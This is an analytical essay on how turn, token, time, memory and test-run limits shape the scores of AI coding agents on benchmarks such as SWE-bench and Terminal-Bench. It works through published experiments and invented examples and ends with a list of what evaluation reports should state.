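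Sharma and colleagues also tried a stricter protocol, with at most three test runs and one graded submission per problem. All scores fell, but the agents stayed in broadly the same order. Because the protocol tightened both limits together, the results don't show which one lowered scores more. The stable order isn't surprising, since the gaps between strong and weak agents under the main protocol were as wide as 79 problems against 4.

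### Turn limits on real software issues

Gao and Peng of ByteDance provide the most detailed results on turn limits. They ran three 2025 models on 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, first without a limit and then with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns each model had used. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet took a median of 52 turns without a limit, so its 50th-percentile limit was 52.

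They also recalculated the results of the unlimited runs, counting every run that exceeded the limit as a failure. They present these figures as the scores of agents without reminders, but no agent ran under a silent cap. The figures are an estimate of *F*(*k*), and they appear in the table beside the scores from the real capped runs.

| Model | Turn limit | Solved, predicted by *F*(*k*) | Solved in capped runs | Wrong patch | No patch |
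|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44 | 24 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 46 | 63 | 26 | 11 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64 | 63 | 71 | 26 | 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | – | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 20 | 26 | 11 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5 | 39 | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5 | 54 | 65 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | – | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.75 | 24 | 49 | 25 | 26 |
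| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40 | 57 | 33 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.25 | 54 | 57 | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | – | 62 | 38 | 0 |

All nine limited agents did better than *F*(*k*) predicts, some by a wide margin. Only 27 of Claude's unlimited runs finished within 44 turns, but it solved 60 tasks when limited to 44. Evidently, Claude could work in far fewer turns than it used without a limit.

Every capped agent was also told at each step how many turns it had left, so it is unclear how much of this came from the reminders. A silent cap would probably have given scores close to *F*(*k*), which suggests that the reminders raised the score by up to 36 tasks. But this estimate includes any effect of adding text to the prompt. It also assumes, as Gao and Peng do, that a silently capped agent would leave an empty patch. If the harness graded the files as they stood, the estimate would probably shrink, as would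 the budget tracker's benefit.

The last two columns show that the limits generally didn't lead to more wrong patches. In eight of the nine conditions with a limit, the agent produced at most one more wrong patch than it did without a limit. Claude produced between 24 and 26 wrong patches under every limit and 25 without one, so its lower scores came almost entirely from runs that ended with no patch.

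Gemini's score collapsed at its lowest limit, while the other two models' scores declined gradually. Gao and Peng call this collapse a "threshold effect". But Gemini's 25th-percentile limit was also the tightest, at 67% of its median run, compared with 85% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4.1. It gave Gemini only 19 turns to find the problem, fix it, test the fix and submit, less than half of what the others had. The collapse may therefore be due more to the tight limit than to the model.

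Gemini solved 65 tasks with a limit of 44.5 turns and 63 with no limit. Gao and Peng call this an improvement of more than 3%, a relative figure based on a difference of two tasks. They ran each setting once, so the difference could easily be chance. They later ran both versions ten times each on a task they had chosen to illustrate the benefit of the limit. The limited agent succeeded eight times, and the unlimited agent, which had failed in the original run, succeeded four times. This suggests that the limit helped on that task, but they picked the task because the limited agent had done better on it.

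### Did the agents get three tries?

The study's turn limits may have been much looser than they appear. Agents had up to three attempts per task to produce a patch and stopped once they produced one. If an agent that ran out of turns got a fresh attempt, Claude could use up to 132 turns on a task instead of 44.

The reported totals suggest that this didn't happen. With a limit of 19 turns, Gemini left 63 tasks without a patch. Three full attempts at each would have taken 63 × 3 × 19 = 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. One full attempt at each would have taken 1,197 turns, leaving a plausible average of about 15 for the other 37 tasks. The figures for GPT-4.1 at its lowest limit also suggest single attempts, because three attempts at its 26 tasks without a patch would leave only about five turns for each of the other 74.

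The paper doesn't specify whether the totals include the extra attempts. If they don't, the scores in the table come from larger budgets than the stated ones, and the reported costs are too low.

### Extending the limit once

Gao and Peng also tested a limit that could be extended once. An agent started with its 25th-percentile limit and, if it ran out, got an extension to the 50th. Another version extended the limit from the 50th to the 75th.

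| Model | Fixed at 50th | Extended from 25th to 50th | Fixed at 75th | Extended from 50th to 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63 | 64 | 71 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 55 | 65 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 59 |

The scores are practically the same, but the agents with extensions used 8% to 15% fewer turns and cost 6% to 24% less (again with no discount for caching).

They explain the savings by arguing that a fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks. But an agent that finishes an easy task early doesn't use its remaining turns, so this can't be the whole explanation. Under the *F*(*k*) model, a limit of 44 turns extended by 8 gives exactly the same score and number of turns as a fixed limit of 52. If the savings are real, the agent must work differently when the reminder shows a smaller number. An evaluator might get a similar effect by stating a lower limit than the one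 the harness enforces, though nobody has tested that here.

### When a larger budget adds nothing

Past a certain point, extra iterations mostly go to tasks that the agent can't solve. In Chen and colleagues' SWE-CI, where agents have at most 20 rounds, weaker models tended to use up their rounds with requirements still unmet, while stronger models finished the work and stopped early. For every provider's models, the steepest gains came in the first four rounds. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is the model's ability, not the number of attempts.

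That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect because the weaker models never got more than 20 rounds. The curves also plot the best result so far, so they can't fall, and they would flatten for any agent that meets the easy requirements first.

A more direct test varies the cap and counts how many runs reach it. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test with *EpiBench*, a benchmark for research agents that answer linked questions using figures and tables from scientific papers. Raising the limit from 5 steps per question to 10 increased success and sharply reduced failures caused by the limit. Raising it to 15 changed little, and by then most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as combining evidence incorrectly. The tasks don't involve coding, so only the method applies directly to coding agents.

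Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied every limit in the budget by two and by four in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*. The basic budget for a programming problem was 131,072 output tokens, 64 model calls, 128 tool calls and two hours. They tested five inexpensive models on 100 programming problems each (500 attempts).

Doubling the budget raised the number solved from 419 to 450, but quadrupling it lowered the number to 376. These figures don't form an *F*(*k*) curve because the way the models worked also changed with the budget. With double the budget, the model wrote two programs and the harness kept the one that passed more of the public examples. With quadruple the budget, the model wrote three programs and then judged them itself, and it often failed to name a valid choice.

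To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues went back to the saved programs and chose among them using only the public examples. Choosing between the first two programs solved 448 problems, about 29 more than the first program alone. Adding the third solved only 5 more, for a total of 453. The loss at the quadruple budget came from the selection step.

None of the multiplied budgets raised the average score on the study's agent tasks, which were workflows in simulated apps and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. With the basic budget, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 3 of 30 command-line tasks, and 13 of its runs reached a token or call limit. It still solved 3 when it had two or four times the budget and drafted several plans before starting. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next solved none at any budget. The average on the app workflows fell, partly because two of the models usually failed to produce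 a plan in the required format and so never started the task.

### Starting again instead of continuing

An evaluator can use a larger budget by raising the cap or by running the agent several times. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared one long agent run with repeated single responses, each starting from scratch, on 216 competitive programming problems, using older models such as OpenAI's o3. The repeated responses solved more problems at every level of spending, and also for the same number of model calls.

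Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, and that attempts are independent. A budget of *C* pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^{C/c} = \exp\left(\frac{C}{c}\ln(1-p)\right).$$

The best kind of attempt is therefore the one with the largest value of −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. This means an agent can have an optimal cap per run, beyond which it is better to start again. Dong and Shigida found such an optimum in their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4. It arose partly because the cost of a run grew almost with the square of its number of calls.

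The benefit of splitting a fixed number of calls into shorter runs depends on how independent the runs are. Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose that on one particular problem, the agent has a 40% chance of success within 3 calls, 60% within 10 and 70% within 30, and that all calls cost the same. One run of 30 calls has a 70% chance of success. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.6% for three runs of 10 calls and 99.4% for ten runs of 3. But if the percentages describe 100 different tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on each, ten runs of 3 calls solve the same 40 tasks each time, while one run of 30 solves 70. Real agents are somewhere between these two cases.

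Restarting also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. The study counted a problem as solved if the judge accepted any of the independent answers, which could number 50 or more. A single agent run apparently submitted only one answer, so some of restarting's advantage may come from the larger number of submissions. The researchers also limit their conclusion to self-contained problems, because an agent fixing a bug in a large codebase must spend its first calls finding the relevant code, and every restart would repeat that work.

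### Does a cap measure ability or speed?

If the cap lies where *F*(*k*) is flat, the score mainly measures which tasks the agent can solve in that harness. Where the curve is steep, the score also measures how quickly the agent solves them, which is one reason agents' rankings can change with the cap. Gemini's results include both cases. With 19 turns, 63 of its 74 failures were runs that produced no patch, compared with only 4 of 35 with 44.5 turns.

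The share of runs that hit the cap doesn't by itself show whether the cap is high enough to measure ability. Many of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's command-line runs reached a limit, yet a larger budget didn't help. A run that hits a limit can also succeed if the harness still grades its final state, as happened with two of the 13 command-line tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in the study by Yang and colleagues. An evaluator can check the cap by repeating the runs that hit it and failed, with twice the budget. If almost none succeed, the original cap was high enough. Even without this check, a low share of capped runs is reassuring, because it limits how much a larger cap could raise the score.

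Speed can be worth measuring, since turns cost money and users have to wait for them. A silent cap measures how fast the agent normally works, while a stated cap measures how fast it can work when it has to. For Claude 4 Sonnet at 44 turns, the estimated scores were 24 tasks with a silent cap and 60 with a stated one.

A tight cap on test runs instead measures how well an agent writes correct code with little feedback. It doesn't reward speed, because an agent limited to three test runs can still take as many turns as it likes to read and think. Getting code right with little feedback matters less in ordinary software work, where rerunning the tests is usually quick and easy.

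## Can results obtained under different limits be compared?

Scores obtained under different limits can be compared as measures of ability only if neither limit affected the result. Giving every agent the same limit removes one difference, but that limit can still restrict one agent more than another. If nothing enforces the limit, some agents may also exceed it and so have larger budgets than others.

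### How a limit can reverse a ranking

Suppose that agent A solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks within 5 tool calls and 55% within 20, while agent B solves 40% within 5 and 65% within 20. A leads by 10 percentage points if both agents are limited to 5 calls, and B leads by 10 if both are limited to 20. If one agent is allowed 5 calls and the other 20, the agent with 20 leads by 15 points, whichever agent it is.

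| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 5 calls | 50% | 40% | A by 10 points |
| Hard cap of 20 calls | 55% | 65% | B by 10 points |
| Told "at most five", with no enforcement | 50% (stops at 5) | 65% (goes on to 20) | B by 15 points |

Under either hard cap, both agents have the same budget. A leads at 5 calls because it works faster, and B leads at 20 because it eventually solves more tasks. Both rankings are correct, but they compare the agents at different budgets.

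Scores under the soft limit depend on both ability and compliance with the limit. Of B's 15-point lead, 10 points would remain if both agents used 20 calls, and the other 5 come from A stopping when told. Someone who read these scores as results "within five calls" would choose B for a job that strictly allows only five, even though A would do it better. Agents differ in how closely they keep to stated limits, so the evaluator can't assume these differences cancel out.

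Rankings of real models have also changed with the cap. In Gao and Peng's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65 of 100 software issues and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 60 with limits of about 44 turns. With no limit, Claude solved 75 and Gemini 63. Gemini's five-issue lead under the limits could be chance, but Gao and Peng estimate that with a silent cap of the same size, Gemini would have solved 54 and Claude 24, because most of Claude's unlimited runs took more turns than the cap allows.

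### Five iterations against unlimited test runs

Published results often differ in much more than the limit, so a lower score under a tighter limit may not be due to the limit. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 6.2% on 80 Brainfuck problems, in a pipeline that allowed five iterations per problem. Sharma and colleagues report 98.8% for the same model and reasoning setting on the same problems, from an agent with unlimited test runs.

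In the pipeline, the model writes a Brainfuck program, and the software runs it on the test cases and returns the results. The model can then revise the program, up to the limit of five iterations. The model solved 5 of the 80 problems, all in the easiest of four tiers. The agent, which ran in OpenAI's Codex, solved 79.

| | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Graded attempts per problem | Up to 5 | Up to 3 |
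| Separate test runs | None | Unlimited |
| Feedback on a failed attempt | Actual and expected output, with error messages | Number of hidden tests passed |
| Tools | None that the model can call | Shell, file editing and a Brainfuck interpreter |
| Files kept between problems | None described | All files, in one session of 80 problems |

The agent had the tighter limit on graded attempts. It also got less information from each failed attempt, because it never saw what the hidden tests expected. "Five" and "unlimited" count different things here, so comparing them doesn't show which study set the looser limit.

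The agent's tools account for 50 of the 74 problems separating the two scores. When Sharma and colleagues removed the shell and banned programs that generate Brainfuck, the same agent solved only 29 problems, although its test runs were still unlimited. The other 24 problems in the gap can't be attributed to the test-run limit alone, because the pipeline also lacked a persistent workspace and gave different feedback.

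The split between 50 and 24 isn't exact, since these factors probably affect one another. An agent may need several test runs to debug a generator, so a cap of five could hurt its results more than those of an agent writing Brainfuck by hand.

More attempts didn't help much when the model worked without tools or feedback. Sharma and Chopra drew eight independent answers per problem from GPT-5.4 and counted a problem as solved if any passed. This raised its Brainfuck score only from 2.5% to 3.8%, or from two problems to three. Additional rounds with feedback might have helped more. Giving the Codex agent five test runs per problem and changing nothing else would test this directly, but Sharma and colleagues varied the cap on test runs only for Claude models.

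The lower score may have come from either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The March 2026 version of *EsoLang-Bench* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 5 easy Brainfuck problems and 9 easy Befunge-98 problems in this pipeline. A later version reports the same two counts for GPT-5.4. Two models could produce identical counts by coincidence, but anyone citing the 6.2% should say which version it comes from. If the figure belongs to GPT-5.2, the two scores being compared also come from different models.

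The March version also includes an agent, GPT-5.2 in Codex, which had direct access to the interpreter. The agent solved 11 of the 20 easy Brainfuck problems and none of the harder ones, so access to an interpreter didn't guarantee a score near 98.8%.

### A longer prompt under the same cap

A cap can distort the comparison between two conditions even when it is the same for both. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested whether long instructions describing a scientific profession help an agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted each of 60 bioinformatics problems three times with a one-line prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and three times with a detailed profile of a bioinformatician.

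The harness allowed 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes per attempt, and an attempt that reached either limit before answering scored zero. The agent solved the task in 56.7% of attempts with the short prompt and 46.7% with the profile, a difference of −10 percentage points (95% interval −16.7 to −3.3).

| | Short prompt | Profession profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Solved | 102 | 84 |
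| Stopped at the token limit | 44 | 63 |
| Stopped at the time limit | 17 | 25 |
| Other failures | 17 | 8 |
| Solve rate, all attempts | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Solve rate, finished attempts only | 85.7% (102 of 119) | 91.3% (84 of 92) |

The profile used up the budget partly because the harness resends the prompt on every turn and counts its tokens each time, even when they come from the cache. The median profile in the collection is about 4,800 tokens long, so resending it throughout a 40-turn run would use about 193,000 tokens, nearly a third of the budget. A cap on turns wouldn't have counted these tokens.

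That may not be the whole explanation, because the profile also changed how the agent used its tools, and more attempts ran out of time as well as tokens. The 10-point loss shows which prompt solves more problems within 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes, but it doesn't establish that the profile made the agent's reasoning worse.

Comparing only the attempts that finished, an obvious fix, reverses the result. Across all three runs, the profile is then ahead by 5.6 points (last row of the table). For the first run, Kassis reports that the agent solved about 88% of finished attempts with either prompt, and warns that this doesn't show equal reasoning quality.

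The prompt affects which attempts finish, so the filter leaves a different set of attempts for each prompt, and the reversal doesn't mean the profile helped. Suppose a benchmark has ten easy problems that an agent always solves quickly and ten hard ones that take it a long time and that it solves half the time. With a short prompt, it finishes all 20 and solves 15, or 75%. With a long prompt, it runs out of tokens on every hard problem and finishes only the ten easy ones, so it scores 100%. The agent did no better on any problem with the long prompt, and its score rose because the cap removed the hard ones.

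The same thing may have happened here. The short prompt led to 27 more finished attempts and 18 more solved ones, a success rate of 67% for the difference. That is well below the 91% for finished attempts with the profile, as expected if the additional ones were on harder problems. A better fix would be to rerun both conditions with a budget that few attempts exhaust.

The experiment also had a soft limit of "under about 20 minutes", stated in the prompt, and a hard cap of 35 minutes, enforced by the harness. Of the 360 attempts above, 42 reached the hard cap, so more than a tenth ran well past the soft limit.

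Other problems with the experiment are less likely to explain the whole difference. Kassis restarted 19 jobs that had hung, giving each a fresh budget, but the difference is still 10 points if all 19 are scored as failures. Some attempts may have reused software that earlier ones had installed. The results of the three runs differed quite a bit, with the profile behind by 11.7 points, then 18.3, then 0. Kassis works for the organisation that made the profiles, although this result goes against its interest.

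### Memory limits work like iteration caps

Two agents with the same iteration limits can still face different tests if their machines limit memory and processing power differently. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and changed only how much memory and processing power each task could use. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest of six settings.

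Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system and the leaderboard's both used the memory limit that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, but Anthropic's killed a task as soon as it exceeded the limit, while the leaderboard's allowed brief excesses.

When the resource limit was raised from the strict setting to three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score didn't clearly change, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. For the same reason, a larger iteration cap may not raise a score even when many runs reach the old cap.

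Extra memory began to help agents solve tasks once resources exceeded three times the recommended level. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so avoiding crashes can explain less than half of the gain. With more memory, agents could use approaches that a tighter limit ruled out. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausted the memory under a tight limit before they had written any code. Other models implemented the mathematics with Python's standard library and stayed within the limit. The memory limit therefore partly determined which model did better.

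The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Raising the available memory fivefold increased the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction on several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Time limits also complicate comparisons, because an agent has time for fewer turns when the model's provider responds slowly. Anthropic has seen scores vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, although it hasn't measured the effect. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

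Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Repeating the evaluation reduces this error but not the error from mismatched limits, which shifts every repetition in the same direction.

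### Giving every agent the same cap

A single hard cap is the simplest way to prevent the reversal that a soft limit causes, and it gives every agent the same budget in at least one unit. The evaluator should also tell all the agents about the cap in the same words, or tell none of them.

The same cap won't be equally tight for every model. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) gave the SWE-agent harness a budget of $1 per issue on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The harness averaged 181 model calls per issue with GPT-4o-mini, 36 with Qwen3-32B and 29 with Llama 3.3 70B.

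Fan and colleagues attribute the larger number to GPT-4o-mini's low price, which let it make more calls before reaching the dollar cap. Price can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 is cheaper at the prices they list. At those prices, the average run used tokens worth $0.06 with Qwen3, $0.07 with Llama and $1.24 with GPT-4o-mini, before any discount for cached text. The cap therefore mostly affected GPT-4o-mini, while the other two models usually stopped long before reaching it. The additional calls didn't help much, since GPT-4o-mini resolved 10% of the issues and Qwen3 resolved 28%.

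An evaluator could instead set a different cap for each model, based on how many turns it normally takes, as Gao and Peng did. That makes the caps more equally tight, but gives more turns to models that normally use more. This is useful for studying how one model responds to pressure, but unsuitable for ranking several models.

No unit for the budget is neutral, so the choice should depend on what the evaluation is for. Tokens or dollars make sense when cost matters, and test runs when the question is how much feedback an agent needs.

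### Plotting the score against the budget

Plotting the resolve rate at every budget removes the need to choose a single cap. In the invented example, if both agents' scores rise at a steady rate between 5 and 20 calls, the two curves cross at 12.5 calls. A reader would then choose A for budgets of up to 12 calls and B for larger ones.

One can draw such a graph by running each agent just once, under a large cap that it isn't told about, and recording when it solves each task. This only roughly estimates the scores under smaller caps. The estimate can be far too low if agents know about the smaller cap when they work under it, as it was for Claude 4 Sonnet, and too high if they reuse work from one task to the next.

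Running every cap separately gives reliable figures but requires more calls. Caps of 5, 10 and 20 calls need up to 35 calls per task, compared with up to 20 for a single run at the highest cap. Repeating each run to reduce the effect of chance multiplies both numbers.

Fan and colleagues reduce each graph to a single number, which they call effectiveness under a budget. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen ceiling, scaled so that an agent that solved every task instantly would score 100%. Their ceilings are 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of processor time and 30 minutes of the model's own computing time. If *F*(*b*) is the share of tasks resolved within budget *b* and *B* is the ceiling, the score is

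$$S = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B F(b)\,db = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,b_i \le B}\left(1-\frac{b_i}{B}\right),$$

where *N* is the number of tasks and *b*ᵢ is the amount the agent used on a task it resolved. The second form shows how the score treats each task. With a ceiling of 2 million tokens, a task resolved with 500,000 tokens earns 0.75 of a point, and one resolved with 1.9 million earns 0.05. An unresolved task earns nothing, whatever it cost.

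Systems can rank differently on this number than on resolve rate. Fan and colleagues compared five systems, all running Qwen3-32B.

| System | Resolve rate | Score under token budget | Score under processor-time budget | Processor seconds per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0% | 46.7% | 30.3% | 677.7 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 5.5 |
| OpenHands | 34.0% | 22.7% | 32.7% | 72.2 |
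| SWE-agent | 28.0% | 21.8% | 27.7% | 21.4 |
| Agentless-mini | 28.0% | 27.5% | 28.0% | 0.8 |

Agentless resolves the most issues. It writes many candidate fixes and runs tests to choose among them, which takes few tokens but a lot of processor time. It therefore ranks first under the token budget but third under the processor-time budget, where AutoCodeRover ranks first. The evidence is thin because Agentless resolved only five more issues than AutoCodeRover (24 against 19) and the models are old.

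Fan and colleagues also score AutoCodeRover above Agentless on the model's computing time, 33.1% to 29.9%. That reversal is doubtful, because AutoCodeRover averaged 51 seconds per resolved issue and Agentless averaged 151. Under a 30-minute ceiling, those averages should give scores of about 37% for AutoCodeRover and 44% for Agentless.

The area under the curve also leaves out much of the useful information in the graph. Agents A and B both average exactly 52.5% between 5 and 20 calls. Comparing only these averages would show a tie, even though each agent leads by 10 points at one end of the range. The ranking also depends on the upper limit the evaluator chooses. Between 5 and 10 calls, A averages about 51% and B about 44%. Between 5 and 40 calls, if neither agent solves anything new after 20, B averages about 60% and A about 54%.

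The score also excludes the cost of failed runs. Fan and colleagues found that SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini used about 8.9 million tokens per issue when it failed and 1.9 million when it succeeded. A version that gave up on hopeless issues after 100,000 tokens would get the same score, provided it still resolved the same issues at the same cost. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone paying for the runs, so reports should give the average cost of all runs, including failures, beside the score.

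### Repairing results that already exist

If an evaluator has already run agents under a soft limit, they can make the comparison fairer by cutting every log at the stated number of calls. In the invented example, this would keep B's first five calls and discard the other 15. B's score would fall from 65% to 40%, and A would lead by 10 points, as it does under a hard cap of five.

The repair works only if the evaluator can grade B's work as it stood after the fifth call, which requires saving the files after every call or recording enough to rebuild them. The evaluator can shorten B's run to five calls this way, but can't tell from A's log what A would have done with 20.

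Cutting the logs may also be unfair to B. An agent that treats a five-call limit as advice might spend all five calls reading the code, intending to edit it later. If it had known that the harness would stop it after five, it might have made an edit sooner. The shortened logs therefore estimate how B would do under a silent cap, and may understate what B could do under a stated one. Rerunning B with the cap enforced takes at most five calls per task, which will often be less work than debating the estimate.

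The most useful addition to results obtained under a hard cap is the number of runs that reached it, which takes little effort to publish. Unless agents spoil correct work, the score under a larger silent cap would be at least the reported score, and at most that score plus the share of runs that reached the original cap and failed.

In Kassis's experiment, the short prompt's score could rise from 56.7% to at most 90.6%, and the profile's from 46.7% to at most 95.6%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so either could score higher under a larger budget. But if two agents scored 60% and 50% and the cap had stopped only 2% of each agent's runs, a larger silent cap couldn't change their order.

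The counts should be separate for each agent. If the cap stops 1% of one agent's runs and 39% of another's, an overall figure of 20% hides the difference. It also helps to report each limit separately, because a run that exhausted its tokens, one that ran out of time and one that crashed for lack of memory need different remedies.

### When to set generous or tight limits

Generous limits are better for finding out what a model can do, because an agent that fails under a tight cap may be incapable or only slow. Confusing the two is serious when the evaluation is checking for a dangerous ability. People relying on the result might conclude that the model lacks the ability, when someone who wanted to misuse it could let it run for longer.

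No single limit is generous for every task, so evaluators need to test whether a limit is generous. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0, following the method in Anthropic's study. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one. An evaluator could set an iteration cap the same way, by raising it until the score stops changing and then choosing a value somewhat above that point. The test may need to be repeated for stronger or slower agents.

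Unsuitable limits can make some tasks look harder than they are. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported the effects of revising 28 tasks for version 2.1. Agents solved several tasks that no tested agent had solved before, and the largest gains came on tasks whose original versions had unsuitable resources, outdated components or faulty instructions. The maintainers changed all of these at once, so the gains can't be attributed to resources alone.

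The main drawback of generous limits is that they cost more money, much of which is spent on runs that fail anyway. Generous limits can also favour agents that rely on brute force. An agent that tries hundreds of fixes may outscore one that solves slightly fewer tasks but finds the right fix in ten calls, although most users would prefer the second.

Tight limits suit an evaluation of efficiency, provided they restrict the quantity users care about. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACOArena, a programming contest in which agents spend credits from one fixed pool on generated tokens, local tests and elapsed time. Agents have to decide whether another test is worth the credits, and frontier models struggled to balance their spending across the three. A shared pool avoids a separate cap for each resource, but the charge for each resource then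 matters as much as the size of the pool. Raising the charge for tests shifts the advantage from agents that test often to agents that reason for longer before testing.

Efficiency tests should normally state their limits in the prompt, because planning around a known budget is part of being efficient. To measure both ability and efficiency, an evaluator can run the test with one generous cap and one tight cap and publish both scores. This takes fewer runs than plotting a full curve of scores across many caps, and readers can still see whether the ranking changes between the two.

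### What a report must state

Scores on the same benchmark may not even cover the same number of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. The 23 missing problems leave the score on the full set uncertain by up to 4.6 points, enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

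A report that others can compare with their own results should state:

- the unit and size of every limit, including tokens, money, time and memory, and how the harness counts each one
- the exact words in which the agent learned about each limit, and whether it saw a running count
- what enforced the limit, and whether unfinished work could still earn credit
- for each agent, how many runs ended at each limit and how many of those succeeded
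- for a soft limit, how much each agent actually used and how often it went over
- the versions of the model, harness and benchmark, with the tools and feedback available to the agent
- which tasks ran, how many times, and how much the score varied between repetitions
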